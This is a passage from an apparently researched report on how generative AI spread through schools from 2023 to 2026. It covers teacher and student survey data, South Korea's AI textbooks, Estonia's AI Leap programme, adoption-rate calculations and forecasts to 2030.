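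For 2025, RAND's figure is seven points lower than Gallup's, even though Gallup recruited its teachers from RAND's panel. The gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in the subjects the teachers taught. Gallup asked about nine kinds of work, including administrative tasks, so a science teacher who used AI only for paperwork would have counted as a user.

Companies that sell to teachers report higher shares. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) describes a worldwide poll of 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff by TPT (Teachers Pay Teachers), an online marketplace for lesson materials. The 80% combines the 58% who used AI regularly or occasionally with the 22% who had tried it once or twice. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) shows a similar gap in a single American district, where 94% of educators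 used AI in some capacity but only 56% used it regularly.

Measuring speed within one survey avoids most of these problems. The EdWeek Research Center's results for 2024 and 2025 imply a 10-to-90 time of a little over three and a half years. RAND's figures of 25% and 53% give about the same result if they are about a year apart and cover similar teachers. That is somewhat shorter than the four and a half years for students' use of AI for homework, and a year longer than the principals' answers suggest.

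### Every week, and in lessons

Teachers began using AI regularly much later than they began experimenting with it. In spring 2024, only 4% of the teachers in RAND's survey used AI to plan lessons at least once a week. Between 43% and 48%, depending on the subject, took materials from TPT (Teachers Pay Teachers) that often. By spring 2025, Gallup found that 32% of teachers used AI weekly for at least one of the nine tasks it asked about, while 28% used it monthly or less.

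A year later, Ipsos asked teachers how many days a week they used AI for planning and other preparation or administration, and 53% said one or more. Weekly use may have grown by two-thirds since Gallup's survey, although the share of teachers using AI at all barely changed. It may also not have grown at all, because Ipsos asked for a whole number of days in an average week, so a teacher who used AI every fortnight had to choose between zero and one. Without those who answered "one", the share is 31%, almost the same as Gallup's.

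Far fewer teachers use AI while they are teaching. In the Ipsos poll, 74% said they never did so in a typical week, and 23% said they did on at least one day. More, 41%, said their students used AI in class at least one day a week. In RAND's 2024 survey, 36% of the teachers who used AI had introduced it to students, or about 9% of all teachers surveyed. AI has therefore probably become much more common in classrooms since 2024, although some of the student use reported in 2026 may be against the teacher's wishes.

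Teachers in England also use AI more for preparation than for teaching. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports on surveys by Teacher Tapp, which asks more than 10,000 teachers there three questions a day through a phone app. By autumn 2025, more than half used AI for school work every week, and only 12% had never used it. Of those who had used it, 54% did so to plan lessons and 11% to deliver them.

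Teacher Tapp also asked whether teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson. Only 14% had, nearly all of them for just part of the plan. This is a better measure than most, because teachers don't have to recall a whole year or estimate their average use over a week. It also shows that weekly users can be planning only a few of their lessons with AI. Someone who gives twenty lessons a week and plans three of them with AI is a weekly user, but would answer yes only about one time in seven.

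In England, 46% of teachers who had used AI for school work used it for marking, though Wespieser describes this use as limited in depth. Among American teachers who used AI, only 15% told Ipsos that they used it for grading or written feedback. The difference may come partly from the wording of the survey questions, since a teacher who uses AI only to draft a mark scheme might still count that as using it for marking.

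Estimates of how much time AI saves also depend on how the question is asked. Gallup asked weekly users about separate tasks, and their estimates added up to an average of 5.9 hours a week. When Ipsos asked all users for an overall figure, 8% said more than five hours, and 43% said less than one hour or none. Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026) fits the lower estimates better, since it reports little effect on working hours in the UK. If AI saves most teachers an hour or two, those who dislike it lose little by refusing it.

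### Why some teachers refuse

Most teachers in England who don't use AI seem able to learn it. Among non-users in the Teacher Tapp survey, 19% said they lacked confidence in learning to use it. Far more doubted that its information was reliable (56%), or worried about cheating and plagiarism (46%) or about pupils relying on it too much (46%). And 35% thought it wouldn't save time because they would have to check its output.

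Some American teachers object to any use of AI in education. In a survey described in the University of Illinois' *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI*, 32% of teachers never used AI in the classroom, and 44% of those said one reason was that AI should not be used in education. Others said they lacked the knowledge or skills, or felt overwhelmed by new technologies. Only a few mentioned poor access to equipment. The results are unweighted, so they may not represent all Illinois teachers.

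Ipsos asked every teacher in its poll about students' use of AI, but didn't ask non-users for their reasons. More than half said the view that AI is mostly a shortcut for avoiding work matched their own very or extremely well, and about as many said the same of the view that it makes critical thinking harder to learn. Only 3% said so of the view that it helps students who are behind to catch up.

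Many teachers use AI despite these worries. While 62% had used it for work, only 9% called its effect on education positive, so at least half of all teachers had used it without thinking it was good for schools overall. The reverse was true of instructional television, which educators were more eager to see expand nationally than to keep in their own classrooms.

Teachers are less hostile than the 9% suggests, because about half of them chose "a mix of positive and negative". In a summer 2025 EdWeek Research Center survey of teachers, principals and district leaders, 43% expected AI to be good for teaching and learning over the next five years and 47% expected it to be bad (Prothero, 2026, *What's Holding Educators Back From Adopting AI*).

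Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement*, interviewed 22 teachers in a large American district that had encouraged staff to use MagicSchool, an AI program designed for teachers. The teachers were glad to hand over routine tasks but feared losing something if AI took over the thinking and relationships involved in teaching. Cuban had described a similar feeling about earlier machines. Because the 22 volunteered and most had already tried several AI tools, the interviews are better evidence of which tasks users are willing to give to AI than of why other teachers refuse to use it.

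Most teachers in the 1999 federal survey named barriers to using computers that were more practical, such as too few machines and too little time to learn. In Ertmer's terms, the main reasons for not using technology have moved from first-order barriers like these towards second-order ones, the teachers' own beliefs.

Part of that shift comes from who answered. The 1999 survey covered all teachers, at a time when about half used computers or the internet in class. The English non-users are the last 12%, and teachers who only needed a login or an afternoon's training have probably already started. The last people to adopt any technology are likely to have the most principled objections. Their answers don't show that training no longer matters, especially as 44% of American educators in the EdWeek Research Center's October 2025 survey had received none on AI.

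Teachers still worry about reliability, though in a new form. The teachers Cuban described wanted to know how often a machine broke down, while today's teachers worry about whether AI's information is accurate. A teacher can see that a projector has failed, but a false statement in a worksheet looks the same as a true one, so teachers need to check every worksheet AI produces. Better models should reduce this problem, but they won't resolve the objection that students should write their own essays, and could strengthen it by writing better ones.

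### The flat year

American teachers' use of AI stayed roughly level from 2025 to 2026. It would have reached about 84% if it had followed the logistic curve through the EdWeek Research Center's 2024 and 2025 results. Sampling error is far too small to hide a rise of more than 20 points, and Gallup's figures are also flat over nearly the same period.

Differences in wording explain why surveys put teachers' use of AI anywhere from 53% to 80%, but they can't easily explain why a survey that repeats its question later gets the same result. Teachers may now understand the question differently, however. Waymond Jackson, who runs a non-profit that teaches digital skills, told Langreo that teachers no longer have to look for AI because companies have built it into common tools. Teachers who use AI in a program they have had for years may not think of themselves as using it, so a survey could miss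 some of the growth.

Two other surveys found that use was still rising. HMH's *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past* reports that the share of educators using AI in their work rose from 10% in 2023 to 67% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. HMH is a publisher that sells AI software for giving feedback on writing, and its 2023 figure is lower than any other survey's, so its trend may be too steep. Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* also describes use as growing, based on a survey that asked educators in one state the same questions in 2025 and 2026. Gallup and the EdWeek Research Center survey the whole country and don't sell classroom software, so their results are better evidence of the national trend.

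The levelling-off is therefore probably real, but there are good reasons to doubt that 60% is the limit. Teachers in England do much the same job with the same chatbots, and 88% of them had used AI by late 2025. That figure comes from a daily survey on a phone app, whose users may be unusually comfortable with technology, though Wespieser says the app's results closely match those of random-sample surveys. Tes reported in August 2026 that use in the UK was still rising steeply, although teachers' enthusiasm for AI was falling fast.

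American teachers' plans also suggest a higher ceiling. In the EdWeek Research Center's 2025 results, 61% were using AI, and 21% had never used it and didn't plan to. The remaining 18% or so were neither using it nor ruling it out, so the share using AI would reach 79% if all of them started.

Use in the same survey has stalled before, slipping from 34% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, but it rose above 34% within a year. The share of teachers with at least some training in AI grew from 29% in early 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025, which probably helped end that first pause.

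Adoption most likely paused for a second time in 2026, but more training may do less to end this pause than it did to end the first. In a survey of 651 teachers in February and March, 37% were only slightly eager, or not eager at all, to learn more about using AI in their teaching, according to Education Week (2026). The next increase may come mostly from existing users, who have so far largely kept AI out of their lessons.

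## Schools and governments respond to AI, 2023 to 2026

A teacher can write a quiz with AI without asking anyone, but only a school can set rules for its students, train its whole staff or change how it assesses work. By June 2025, 90% of American principals said their teachers were using AI, yet most of their schools still had no written policy on it. Some governments tried to speed up adoption in schools by buying AI for them or making lessons about it compulsory.

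### Why use can spread without integration

Campos and Singleton, whose survey produced the 90% figure, explain the gap with a simple economic model. Slightly simplified, a school that uses AI gets a payoff of

V = L + B(I) − C(I)

L is the value of casual use, such as quicker lesson planning, and I is the school's level of integration. B is the added benefit of integration, and C is its cost, much of it in staff time. With no integration, B and C are zero and the payoff is L, so the school uses AI if L is positive. It invests in training or rules only if the first step adds more to B than to C, and stops when the next step would add more to C than to B.

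Suppose a school has forty teachers, and casual use of AI saves each of them an hour a week. Training them all for a day would take forty days of staff time. If the principal expects the better lessons to be worth only 25 days of that time, the school skips the training, and all forty teachers keep using AI casually. Researchers surveying the school would then find that every teacher uses AI but none has integrated it into their teaching, even though everyone at the school acted reasonably.

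A technology may need complementary investments, such as training and rules, before it brings its full benefits. The model assumes these are worth more when the AI is better, so this principal might hold the training day after all if the chatbot improved. But a better chatbot also raises L, which the school gets without investing anything. The model therefore predicts that integration will grow as AI improves, but not how quickly.

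The model's test for whether a school starts investing also applies to one small step at a time. A written policy and teacher training in how to apply it may each be worthless without the other, so each would fail the test alone, even if the two together were worth the cost. A school in that position could go without both until somebody outside the school paid for them.

Integration can matter a good deal to students. Campos and Singleton cite a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

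### What American schools have in place

According to the principals, staff at about 64% of schools had received some training in AI by June 2025, when 58% of schools had no written policy. The following winter, 76% of principals surveyed said their school had no licence for an AI tutoring program. Asked what they told students, 48% of principals said their school encouraged AI use with clear rules and 46% said it discouraged AI without banning it, which leaves about 6% that prohibited it. The 48% with clear rules and the 58% with no written policy add up to more than 100%, so some schools must have claimed to have clear rules without a written policy.

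Campos and Singleton combined seven measures into an index of AI integration: written policy, encouragement of student use, teachers' use, the principal's own use, plans for the next three years, tutoring licences and staff training. Schools with more poor students scored slightly lower. Where the share of students who qualify for subsidised lunches was about 27 percentage points higher, scores were roughly a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, scored 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations below other public schools. Private schools scored about 0.4 below, which would put a typical one near the 34th percentile of public schools.

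A school that has carefully considered AI and decided to keep it out will score low on an index that gives points for encouraging and using AI. That alone could have produced the gaps, but the researchers still found them when they used a separate index based only on written policies, tutoring licences and training.

Poorer schools tend to be in smaller districts, and district size accounted for about 36% of the gap between poorer and richer public schools. Writing a policy can take a small district with three schools as much work as a large one with a hundred. Spending per pupil explained little more of the gap. The E-rate helped poor schools catch up on wiring by paying most of the cost, but these results suggest that money alone would help them less with AI.

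Principals named obstacles such as cost, student misuse and teachers' lack of skills, but none of these predicted integration well. The best predictor was the principal's belief that AI had already improved learning, which was associated with an integration score half a standard deviation higher. This belief could be a result of investing in AI as well as a cause, since a principal who has paid for training and software has a reason to think they worked.

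To test whether the survey's low response rate had distorted the gaps between schools, Campos and Singleton randomly offered some principals money. An offer of $10 or more raised the response rate from 1.3% to 1.9%, and the gaps stayed about the same. This makes bias less likely, but it can't show what the other 98% would have answered.

The EdWeek Research Center has asked teachers themselves about training since 2023. The first two results below come from Langreo (2025), in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast, But Still Has a Long Way*, and the last two from Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*

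| Survey | Any training in AI | Several sessions | Ongoing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13% | – | – |
| October 2024 | 42% | – | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | 14% | 5% |
| February–March 2026 | 58% | 22% | 9% |

Most of the growth in AI training for teachers came before October 2024. At the pace since then, training would take more than nine years to spread from 10% to 90% of teachers. This estimate is rough because each survey covered only several hundred people. More encouragingly, the share of teachers with several sessions or ongoing training rose from 19% to 31% within about five months.

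Much of this training is about casual use. Anthony Salutari, a high-school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that his school started by showing teachers how AI could help with lesson plans, schedules and emails to parents, and found it harder to move on to using AI in teaching. In the model, a session on writing emails raises L but does not change I.

School plans may be changing faster than training. In Michigan Virtual's surveys, the share of administrators who said their school or district had added AI to its plans, or was revising them to include it, rose from 31% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 72% in 2026. But the 2026 survey had only 136 respondents in all, and the 72% figure is consistent with 13 out of 18 administrators. From 2025 to 2026, educators' average trust in AI fell from 58 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100.

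Europe has a similar gap between use and guidance. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report, cites a survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. Of these students, 79% had used AI for homework or assignments, and 47% said somebody had shown them how.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that digital textbooks with built-in AI would enter schools in 2025. The books were mainly adaptive software rather than general chatbots like ChatGPT. Adaptive software adjusts the pace and difficulty of lessons to each student and reports progress to the teacher. According to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, the ministry planned to start in March 2025 with four grades and a few subjects, including English and mathematics, and to reach every school by 2028.

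The ministry rushed the AI textbooks. State auditors found that it had decided on them in seven internal meetings, without running a pilot or asking teachers, students or parents whether they wanted them (Asia Business Daily, *Board of Audit and Inspection*). It gave publishers the technical standards about three months after telling them to start, so some had to redesign their systems. According to a lawmaker quoted by Rest of World, a printed textbook normally takes 18 months to develop and nine months to review, but the AI textbooks got 12 months and three months.

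Until January 2025 the ministry intended to make the textbooks compulsory. After protests and a lawsuit from a teachers' union and parents' groups, it let each school decide whether to use them in the first year, and about 37% did. The auditors found that, on average, 60% of students in the participating schools never logged in between March and the end of May, and only 8.1% used the textbooks on more than ten days. If those schools were of average size, about 3% of all the students the textbooks were meant for used them that often.

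Daegu shows the difference between availability and use most clearly. There, 98.9% of schools, including all elementary and middle schools, had adopted the textbooks, and 99% of students had signed up to the platform. Yet the login rate was 14% in the third grade of elementary school, 12% in the first year of middle school and 7% in the first year of high school, according to ministry figures reported in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’…“실제로 쓰는 학생, 10명 중 1명뿐* (진, 2025). The lawmaker who presented the figures opposed the programme and suspected the city of pressuring schools. Any such pressure led schools to adopt the textbooks and students to sign up, but very few students logged in.

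Some of the problems came from haste. Ko Ho-dam, a high-school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical faults had delayed all his classes and that the lessons were not tailored to his level. The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers and found that 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had given them up. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the product was a digital copy of the paper textbook and offered little extra. More time might have fixed the faults, but those teachers would still have had no reason to switch to a copy of the paper book. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary-school teacher, instead found that the textbooks saved time and helped struggling students, and he blamed the failure on the rush.

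On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly removed the textbooks' official status, which ended the funding for schools' subscriptions, as Choi (2025) reported in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. The share of schools using them fell to 19% that autumn. The government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), including equipment and teacher training, and publishers had invested about 800 billion won. One publisher blamed politics. The president who championed the textbooks had lost office in April, and his successor had promised to drop the policy. But the auditors' figures on how few students logged in cover the months before the vote, when the textbooks still had their status and funding, so the vote can't explain the low numbers.

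The damage has lasted. 박 (2026) reports in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* that education software companies first laid off developers and then cut back on hiring and new projects.

AI use was widespread among Korean students even without the textbooks. 권 (2026), in *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'*, cites a 2025 survey in which 67.6% of young people had used AI in the past week. The education ministry now plans to give university students free access to the paid versions of existing AI services from March 2027, according to *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (The Korea Times, 2026).

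### Estonia starts with teachers

Estonia's students also adopted AI first. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for learning by early 2024, and that ten months later 47% of teachers had still never used it at work. In February 2025 the government agreed with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to secondary schools. The programme, called AI Leap, also has the support of the founders of Skype and Wise, two technology companies with Estonian roots.

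*For whom and when*, from Estonia's AI Leap programme, describes a plan to reach 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and their 4,700 teachers in the first phase, with 10,000 new tenth-graders joining in autumn 2026. Unlike South Korea, Estonia gave teachers access well before students. From August 2025 every upper-secondary teacher could use premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for free, and schools set up groups in which teachers compared what worked in their subjects. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 59% of teachers had activated their accounts by December and 71% by March 2026.

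In spring 2026, 794 of the 828 Estonian teachers who answered a programme survey, or 96%, used AI in their work. Respondents made up less than a fifth of the teachers in the programme, and keen users were probably more likely to reply. The share using AI had also been rising before the free accounts arrived. Apolitical puts the increase over the school year at 20 percentage points, so if the share ended near 95%, about three-quarters of teachers were already using AI at the start. But teachers' use in the United States hardly changed over the same year, which suggests that free accounts and organised support led some of Estonia's remaining non-users to start using AI.

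For students, a team from the ministry, local universities and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT into a learning app. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper-secondary schools. According to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026), the education minister said in May 2026 that about half of the 20,000 students were using it and that the rest would join that summer. The usage figure therefore partly reflects a gradual rollout.

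Only 182 students rated the app, and they gave it a lukewarm average of 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the percentage who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not recommend it, was −27.5. OpenAI cautions in its report that neither satisfaction nor activated accounts are evidence of learning. The report does not yet include any results on learning.

Schools also differed widely. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews with students and teachers at five schools between February and April. The interviewer was most surprised by the gap between schools, some of which could not create accounts or change passwords. Five schools are too few to show how common this was, but Maine's evaluators had found similar unevenness with laptops.

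The government is going ahead with AI Leap, which is expanding into vocational education in the 2026–27 school year, according to Eurydice's *Estonia*. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has published an independent assessment of the programme's risks, which AI Leap summarises on its website. South Korea's auditors might have wanted similar free accounts for teachers and an early risk assessment in their own country.

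### Lessons, a chatbot and an academy

Beijing's education authorities required primary and secondary schools to give every student at least eight hours of lessons about AI a year from September 2025, and Hangzhou set a minimum of ten. Eight hours is less than 1% of a school year of 180 six-hour days. An order like this can reach every school quickly because schools can fit the hours into existing subjects without reorganising the rest of the timetable. It also doesn't depend on students using AI. Guidelines from China's education ministry in May 2025 barred primary pupils from independently using tools that generate open-ended content, so younger children were to learn about AI with limited access to it.

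In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, which had abandoned its iPad plan a decade earlier, introduced a chatbot called "Ed". It was meant to be a personal assistant that answered students' and parents' questions about grades and attendance and pointed students to suitable lessons. A start-up called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. In June the company put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district took the chatbot offline after paying about $3 million. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. The chatbot was not in service long enough to show whether students would have kept using it. As with the iPads, the district had relied on a product that its supplier had barely tested in schools, but it lost far less money this time.

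In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten, over five years. That comes to less than $60 a teacher, enough for a short course but not for months of coaching. The academy would train about 80,000 teachers a year. By the EdWeek Research Center's figures, the share of teachers with any AI training rose by eight percentage points in the year to autumn 2025, or roughly 250,000 teachers. The academy could therefore add noticeably to existing efforts without changing their scale. Its funders sell AI, which gives them a reason to prefer courses on how to use it over courses on when not to use it.

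### The tutors that schools provide

AI tutors provided by schools are meant to help students learn without doing the work for them. Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, is designed to respond to homework questions with hints and further questions. Students can ask ChatGPT instead, and in Common Sense Media's survey, only 14% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork used a tutoring program.

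Most students may not have had access to an AI tutor, so low use doesn't necessarily mean they rejected the technology. Only about 24% of schools in Campos and Singleton's survey had a licence for one. If those schools were of average size and only their students used such programs, the 14% figure would mean that more than half of the students with access had used one. The true share is probably lower, because some families pay for tutoring programs themselves. The two surveys also covered different groups, and neither figure measures how often students went back after trying a tutor once.

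South Korea is a better test of what happens when schools provide the software, because the auditors counted logins among students who all had access. More than half never opened the digital textbook. But teachers found it no better than paper, so it may not predict how students would use a good AI tutor. Estonia's school app is built on ChatGPT, which students already know, but it still drew more complaints than recommendations, possibly because students were comparing it with the unrestricted version.

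On average, principals guessed that only 25% of their students used AI for personalised tutoring or explanations, and 37% for homework help. Most principals can't see what students do at home, so these guesses are less reliable than the login data.

### Keeping AI out of class

Outright bans on AI are still rare in American schools. Frederick County's school board voted in October 2026 to restrict AI in every grade, which probably put its schools in a small minority, since only 6% of principals surveyed the previous winter reported a ban. But AI already played little part in most lessons. In the same survey, 88% of principals said that when classes used AI, it never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching.

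People who want limits worry mostly about the skills students will stop learning. In Michigan Virtual's 2026 survey, educators wrote that AI could give students fewer chances to think for themselves and do their own work. Some also objected to screen time, the environmental cost and how fast others were pushing AI into schools. Jang Ha-na, a member of one of the groups that sued over the Korean textbooks, argued that centring lessons on tablets weakens literacy and communication.

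Opponents of a ban think schools would lose something useful. Kim Jong-hee, of the Korean publisher Dong-A, argued that students concentrate better on devices they know, and that AI can help children with disabilities, children in rural areas and those who are not confident in Korean. Kim's company sold the textbooks, so his claim about concentration needs evidence beyond his word. His point about access is stronger, because a ban would also affect students who need an explanation in another language, not just those who want AI to write their essays. Salutari argued instead that AI is unlikely to go away and that schools have a responsibility to teach students when to use it.

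In data from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points (about a fifth of a standard deviation) lower in science than those who did not. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD official responsible for the test, warned that this does not show chatbots caused the difference. Weaker students may ask chatbots for help more often.

The two sides also disagree about where AI would do the least harm. Lee Bohm, a former adviser to Seoul's education office, told Rest of World that schools should try AI in homework or practice before bringing it carefully into lessons. Many American teachers would start with lessons instead, because they can't see who did the homework. If a rule keeps AI out of lessons, teachers lose their only chance to watch students use it and correct them.

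## What the record predicts for AI

According to Campos and Singleton, generative AI has spread through American schools faster than almost any earlier classroom technology. Their survey of principals supports this if a school counts as having adopted AI once one of its teachers uses it. On stricter measures, AI's lead shrinks or disappears.

### The 10-to-90 times side by side

In 1981, 18% of American schools had a computer for teaching, and in 1986, 96% did. On a logistic curve, this gives:

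r = [ln(0.96/0.04) − ln(0.18/0.82)] / 5 = [3.18 − (−1.52)] / 5 ≈ 0.94 a year

The 10-to-90 time is 4.39 divided by r, or about 4.7 years. For AI, principals put the share of schools where any teacher used it at 6% in June 2022 and 90% in June 2025:

r = [ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.06/0.94)] / 3 = [2.20 − (−2.75)] / 3 ≈ 1.65 a year

That makes about 2.7 years. Starting from the principals' figure of about 20% for 2023 gives 2.5 years, so the result doesn't depend on the 6% figure, which predates ChatGPT.

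The table sets these beside other measures, including the 6.3 years that classrooms took to get internet connections.

| What the survey counted | Kind of measure | Survey results | 10-to-90 time in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with a computer | availability | 18% (1981), 96% (1986) | 4.7 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| School rooms with internet | availability | 8% (1995), 92% (2002) | 6.3 | NCES |
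| Schools where any teacher uses AI | use | 6% (2022), 90% (2025) | 2.7 | Campos and Singleton |
| Teachers who use AI at least "a little" | use | 32% (2024), 61% (2025) | 3.7 | Langreo |
| High-school students who use AI for homework | use | 49% (May 2025), 63% (December 2025) | 4.5 | K-12 Dive |
| English secondary teachers using whiteboards or similar displays in at least half of lessons | frequent use in lessons | 42% (2005), 64% (2007) | about 10 | Kitchen and colleagues |
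| Teachers with any training in AI | integration | 42% (October 2024), 58% (early 2026) | about 9 | Langreo; Heubeck |

The computer and internet rows count equipment, which a school could own without using, while the AI rows count people who use it. This should make AI look slower, yet AI still spread faster. But the third row counts a school once it has a single user. The closest equivalent to wiring one classroom is one teacher taking up AI, and on that measure the time for AI is 3.7 years. Teachers' use then levelled off in 2026, and including that flat year doubles the time to 7.3 years. AI has therefore spread among teachers either much faster than the internet spread through classrooms or slightly slower, depending on whether the calculation stops in 2025 or 2026.

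Schools could also adopt AI sooner because they already had the laptops and wiring it ran on, whereas part of the 4.7 years computers took was spent buying the machines.

AI's speed advantage over computers was largest before adoption reached 10%, a period that the 10-to-90 time leaves out. On the logistic curve, computers reached 90% of schools in about 1985, eight years after the Apple II went on sale. AI reached 90% about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

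### Lessons and examinations

Computers took much longer to get into lessons. In 1998, some thirteen years after they had reached 90% of schools, only 11% to 24% of secondary teachers in the main academic subjects had students use them often in class. AI is entering lessons faster. In spring 2026, less than a year after it reached 90% of schools, 23% of American teachers told Ipsos that they used AI while teaching on at least one day in a typical week, and 41% said their students used it in class that often. Ipsos set a lower bar than Becker's 1998 survey, whose questions were about a typical student in one particular class. Ipsos would count a teacher who asks a chatbot for an example during a lesson, even if no student uses a computer. Still, a forecast based only on the history of computers would have underestimated how much AI is already used in lessons.

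The whiteboard shows how quickly regular use in lessons can grow when a tool suits whole-class teaching and the government helps pay for it. The ten-year figure is rough because it comes from two surveys, both taken midway through the whiteboard's adoption, that counted slightly different equipment.

Exams have usually been the last part of schooling to accept a new technology. American tests began to allow calculators between eight years (Connecticut) and sixteen years (the SAT) after most students had access to one. Most American teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork by autumn 2025, so if the same lags held, tests would begin to allow chatbots between 2033 and 2041. But examiners have a stronger reason to ban chatbots permanently, because a chatbot can answer nearly all of most exams, while a basic calculator could answer only part of a mathematics exam.

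For now, many schools are moving the other way, towards writing on paper in class. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), the host and Reich discuss a drawback of this approach, which is that students spend lesson time on writing they would once have done at home.

### Forecasts to 2030

The forecasts below are inferences from these rates and from how adoption of earlier technologies slowed as it neared its peak. Each range is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the result, provided the survey question stays the same.

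| Measure, United States | Latest figure | Forecast date | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools where any teacher uses AI | 90% (June 2025) | June 2028 | 97% | 94–99% |
| Teachers who use AI at least "a little" | about 61% (autumn 2026) | autumn 2028 | 73% | 60–85% |
| High-school students who use AI for homework | 63% (December 2025) | December 2027 | 82% | 72–90% |
| Teachers with any training in AI | 58% (early 2026) | autumn 2028 | 80% | 70–88% |
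| Schools with a written AI policy | about 42% (winter 2025–26) | winter 2028–29 | 72% | 58–85% |
| Teachers who use AI while teaching at least one day a week | 23% (spring 2026) | spring 2030 | 42% | 25–63% |

The logistic curve would put the share of schools with at least one AI user above 99% by 2028. The forecast is lower because the last schools to get computers and the last classrooms to get connections took longer than such a curve predicts.

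The forecast range for teachers runs from use staying flat to nearly the level in England, where 88% had used AI by late 2025. The central forecast assumes that about two-thirds of the American teachers who neither use AI nor rule it out will start. For students, the curve through the two homework surveys reaches 92% by December 2027. That would leave room for very few students who avoid AI because they dislike it or see no need for it, so the central forecast is ten points lower.

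At its recent pace, training would reach about 82% by autumn 2028. There is no comparable earlier survey of written policies, so their forecast assumes they spread at the same pace as training, which would take them from 42% to about 75%. Both central forecasts are a little lower than these figures, to allow for small districts that put the work off.

The forecast for AI use in lessons is the least certain. If weekly use while teaching grew as fast as the whiteboard figures imply, it would rise from 23% to 63% by spring 2030. If weekly use instead took twenty years to go from 10% to 90%, it would reach 42% by then. The low end of the forecast allows for almost no growth, which is possible if more schools restrict AI or teachers spend more lesson time on handwritten work.

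The chance that the SAT will let students use a general-purpose chatbot in any scored section before 2033 is probably below 5%. If it ever does, and the lag is sixteen years, as it was for calculators, the change would come in about 2041. A state test or a project-based course could allow chatbots years earlier, as Connecticut did with calculators.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

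The best-known evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast covers adults in general. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64, with 5,014 responses in the main round in August 2024, according to The Decoder. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report in Harvard's student newspaper that 39.4% used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. The polling firm Verasight found in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* that 64% of adults had used AI in the past month around the start of 2026. It calculated that AI had spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones.

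Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute what such comparisons mean in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They point out that a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each one. Most of the 40% or so who used AI in 2024 used it infrequently, and AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think it quite possible that AI has spread much more slowly than the PC by some measures.

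Their point about price doesn't make AI's spread less real, since a low price is one reason to expect a technology to spread quickly. Their point about intensity is stronger, but it remains only a possibility because they give no figure for hours spent on early PCs. Newer data show that most users now use AI regularly but not daily. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of American adults used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users did so every week, but only a quarter did so every day, or about 15% of all adults.

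How fast AI appears to have spread also depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. By that count, AI took seven years to reach 45% of employed Americans. The internet took six years from its commercial opening in 1995 to reach 42% of them at work, and the PC took sixteen years from 1977 to reach 46%. That makes AI about as fast as the internet. But few people outside AI research could have done useful work with GPT-2. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, AI took three and a half years, which makes it clearly the fastest of the three.

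Bick, Blandin and Deming's own later surveys complicate this. Their measure rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database. (The 44.6% is higher than the share first published for that summer.) A logistic curve through these two points has a 10-to-90 time of eleven years, longer than for any school technology in the table. But the curve also implies that 10% of adults were already using generative AI in 2019, which is plainly false. Adults' use must have risen sharply within months of ChatGPT's release and then slowed. The Bass model produces this pattern when publicity and easy access drive adoption more than imitation does. The speed of AI's spread in its first two years is therefore a poor guide to the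 next five.

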